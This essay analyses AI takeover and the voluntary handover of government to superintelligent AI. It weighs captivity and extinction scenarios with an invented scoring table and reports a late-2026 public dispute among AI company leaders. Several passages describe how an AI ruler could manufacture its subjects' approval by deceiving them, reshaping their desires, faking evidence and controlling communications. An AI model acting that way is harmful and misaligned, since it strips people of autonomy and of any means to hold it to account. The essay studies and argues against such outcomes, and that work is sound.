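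Declining aristocrats had better protection in some countries than in others. British lords could block most legislation until 1911, and they shared courts with factory owners, who also wanted secure property. Russian nobles lost their estates without compensation after the revolution of 1917 brought in rulers who did not believe in private ownership of land. Barnett's comparison therefore supports him only if AIs would resemble the factory owners.

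It is also unclear how AIs would become rich peacefully. Humans start out owning everything, and a commenter on Barnett's argument pointed out that AIs would probably earn only enough to cover their running costs, whereas the aristocrats' rivals earned wages. Barnett replied that AIs could become independent in other ways, such as by managing a billionaire's fortune and outliving the billionaire.

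In a New York Times column, Ezra Klein imagines that Americans can press a red button that makes China the world's supreme power. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, drugs that improve their mood and a life of luxury, perhaps without having to work, but they can never undo the decision. Klein argues that the future many AI developers hope for is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

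Anyone who would refuse to press the button seems to agree with Sparrow. But the example combines two possible losses, that of being the leading power and that of being able to govern one's own country. The second is much worse. Most countries have never been the leading power, and Belgians, for example, are not slaves as a result. But an agreement that began with the first loss could lead to the second, and by then it would be too late to cancel the agreement.

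### Contented subjects

According to *When Autonomy Breaks*, no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. The paper cites American defenders of slavery who claimed that slaves were happy. George Fitzhugh wrote in 1857 that they were the happiest people in the world, and James Henry Hammond told the Senate much the same a year later. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had already explained that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

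The paper infers that captives can never be truly happy, but the history supports only the conclusion that enslaved people's cheerfulness was poor evidence of how they felt, because they could not safely contradict their masters. Humans under AI rule might be in the same position. Some could still be happy under a ruler who really did treat them well, though their happiness would not necessarily make the arrangement right.

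*When Autonomy Breaks* also compares rule by a well-meaning AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot make decisions in their own interests. But a human guardian answers to a court, which can end the arrangement, and the person has to be incapable by ordinary standards. Humans under AI rule could be as capable as people are today, only worse at making decisions than the AI. That gap would not normally justify guardianship, just as a financial adviser cannot become her clients' guardian because she makes better financial decisions than they do.

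An AI ruler might also manufacture its subjects' satisfaction. *Varieties of doom* discusses CelestAI, a fictional AI that supplies people with a whole social world in which everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise. According to the essay, people would forget this once they were absorbed in their new friendships, so they would have nothing to complain about. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can find little wrong with such a life, but anyone who wants real friends would regard it as a serious loss, even though the victims would never notice.

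An AI could make people say they were satisfied by improving their lives, by deceiving them or by changing what they want. Suppose a survey finds that 95 per cent of humans are happy with their ruler. If a skilful manipulator could get that figure as easily as a kind ruler could, the survey should not change anyone's opinion about which of them is in charge. Evidence of what happened to people who complained or tried to leave would be more informative, but an AI that controlled all communications could fake that too.

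Acceptable influence is hard to distinguish from manipulation, because nobody chooses their first desires. Parents, schools and advertisers all shape what people want. However, parents cannot control the result exactly, and their children later meet people with different upbringings. If an AI raised every child on Earth to approve of it, they would have no one raised differently to compare themselves with. One possible test is whether people would still approve after learning how they came to do so, but the AI could have shaped that reaction too.

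### Ranking the outcomes

How these lives compare with extinction depends on whose lives count and how much freedom is worth. In the invented example below, being dead or never existing scores 0. A comfortable life in captivity scores 80, an ordinary free life 70, a life of forced labour barely worth living 10, and a life worse than death −50. There are 8 billion people alive now, and 800 billion could live later. The last column subtracts 20 points from the score of every life without freedom. Totals are in billions of points.

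| Outcome | Present people only | All generations | All generations, counting freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable captivity for ever | 640 | 64,640 | 48,480 |
| Comfortable captivity, no children allowed | 640 | 640 | 480 |
| Forced labour now, freedom for later generations | 80 | 56,080 | 55,920 |
| Forced labour for ever | 80 | 8,080 | −8,080 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives worse than death for ever | −400 | −40,400 | −56,560 |

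If only people alive today count, a comfortable life is the best outcome, and it does not matter whether the AI lets anyone have children. If future generations also count, a ban on children is almost as bad as extinction. If freedom counts too, forced labour that eventually ends rises above permanent comfort to become the best outcome, while permanent forced labour falls below extinction.

The ranking of these outcomes depends on how many points a lack of freedom takes away from a life. Above 10 points, permanent forced labour is worse than extinction. At about 11, temporary forced labour becomes better than permanent comfortable captivity. Comfortable captivity is worse than extinction only above 80 points, when a comfortable life without freedom would not be worth living.

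Even strong defenders of freedom need not go that far. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of discovery or economic growth is worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. He is comparing that loss with wealth and progress, not with everyone's death.

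Some people think that a happy life that never begins is no loss to anyone, but that a miserable life makes an outcome worse. On this view, permanent comfort is worth only the 640 points it gives to present people, while permanent torment keeps its full −40,400. Extinction then looks much less bad compared with survival under an unpredictable ruler.

The chance of torment matters even to people who count happy future lives. Suppose survival could lead only to permanent comfort or to torment worse than death. Using the second column's figures, survival would be a worse gamble than extinction if the chance of torment were above about 62 per cent. If the torment were ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 14 per cent. No one has a reliable estimate of that chance. The table also assumes that nobody dies in the takeover, whereas Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die.

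Finally, the example gives no weight to the AIs. If their lives have moral value, as Barnett believes, every row, including the one for extinction, needs another term, which could be far larger than the human ones. Some people therefore welcome the replacement of humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing in San Francisco that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Even if that is acceptable in principle, the AIs likely to replace humans might not be better.

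### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever voluntarily hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Such a handover might be as hard to reverse as a takeover.

"Handover" covers very different proposals. Alexander regards the state as a service provider and sees no reason to let machines collect the rubbish but not write the laws. In one of his examples, an honest and perfectly aligned AI runs for president against four human politicians. If it could lose the next election, people could still overrule it. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the boldest version, in which a godlike AI would arrange the world as it saw fit. She asks how most of humanity could be said to have consented to that. An employee of a large AI lab told her that AI rule was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying.

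Dean Ball calls the expectation that humans will lose their primacy "the silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said people share it because they think the loss is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer. Axios linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told The New York Times in February that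 society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. It also noted his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported him as saying that if curing cancer meant losing all control, that was "a terrible sales pitch".

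Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he notes that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions. He argues that a society should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if they were right, and that the same applies to government by AI. This is close to Sparrow's position. Amodei has mixed views about automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing drugs, and wants limits on AI that builds its own successors. He also accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. He defends his earlier remark about autonomous weapons but does not mention the one about life-critical cases.

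Commentators disagreed about Dario Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considered it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

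Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear when AI drives a single car, but less clear when it runs a country's hospitals, its power grid and most of its civil service, even if elected politicians remain formally in charge. Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable plan for superintelligence that avoids handing control to AI, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

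On 30 November, OpenAI published a statement that partly supports that alternative, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a cap would address Sparrow's worry more directly than a promise of kindness, because it would limit the AI's power and not just its motives. But an AI no cleverer than humans could still dominate them if it controlled the army and the food supply.
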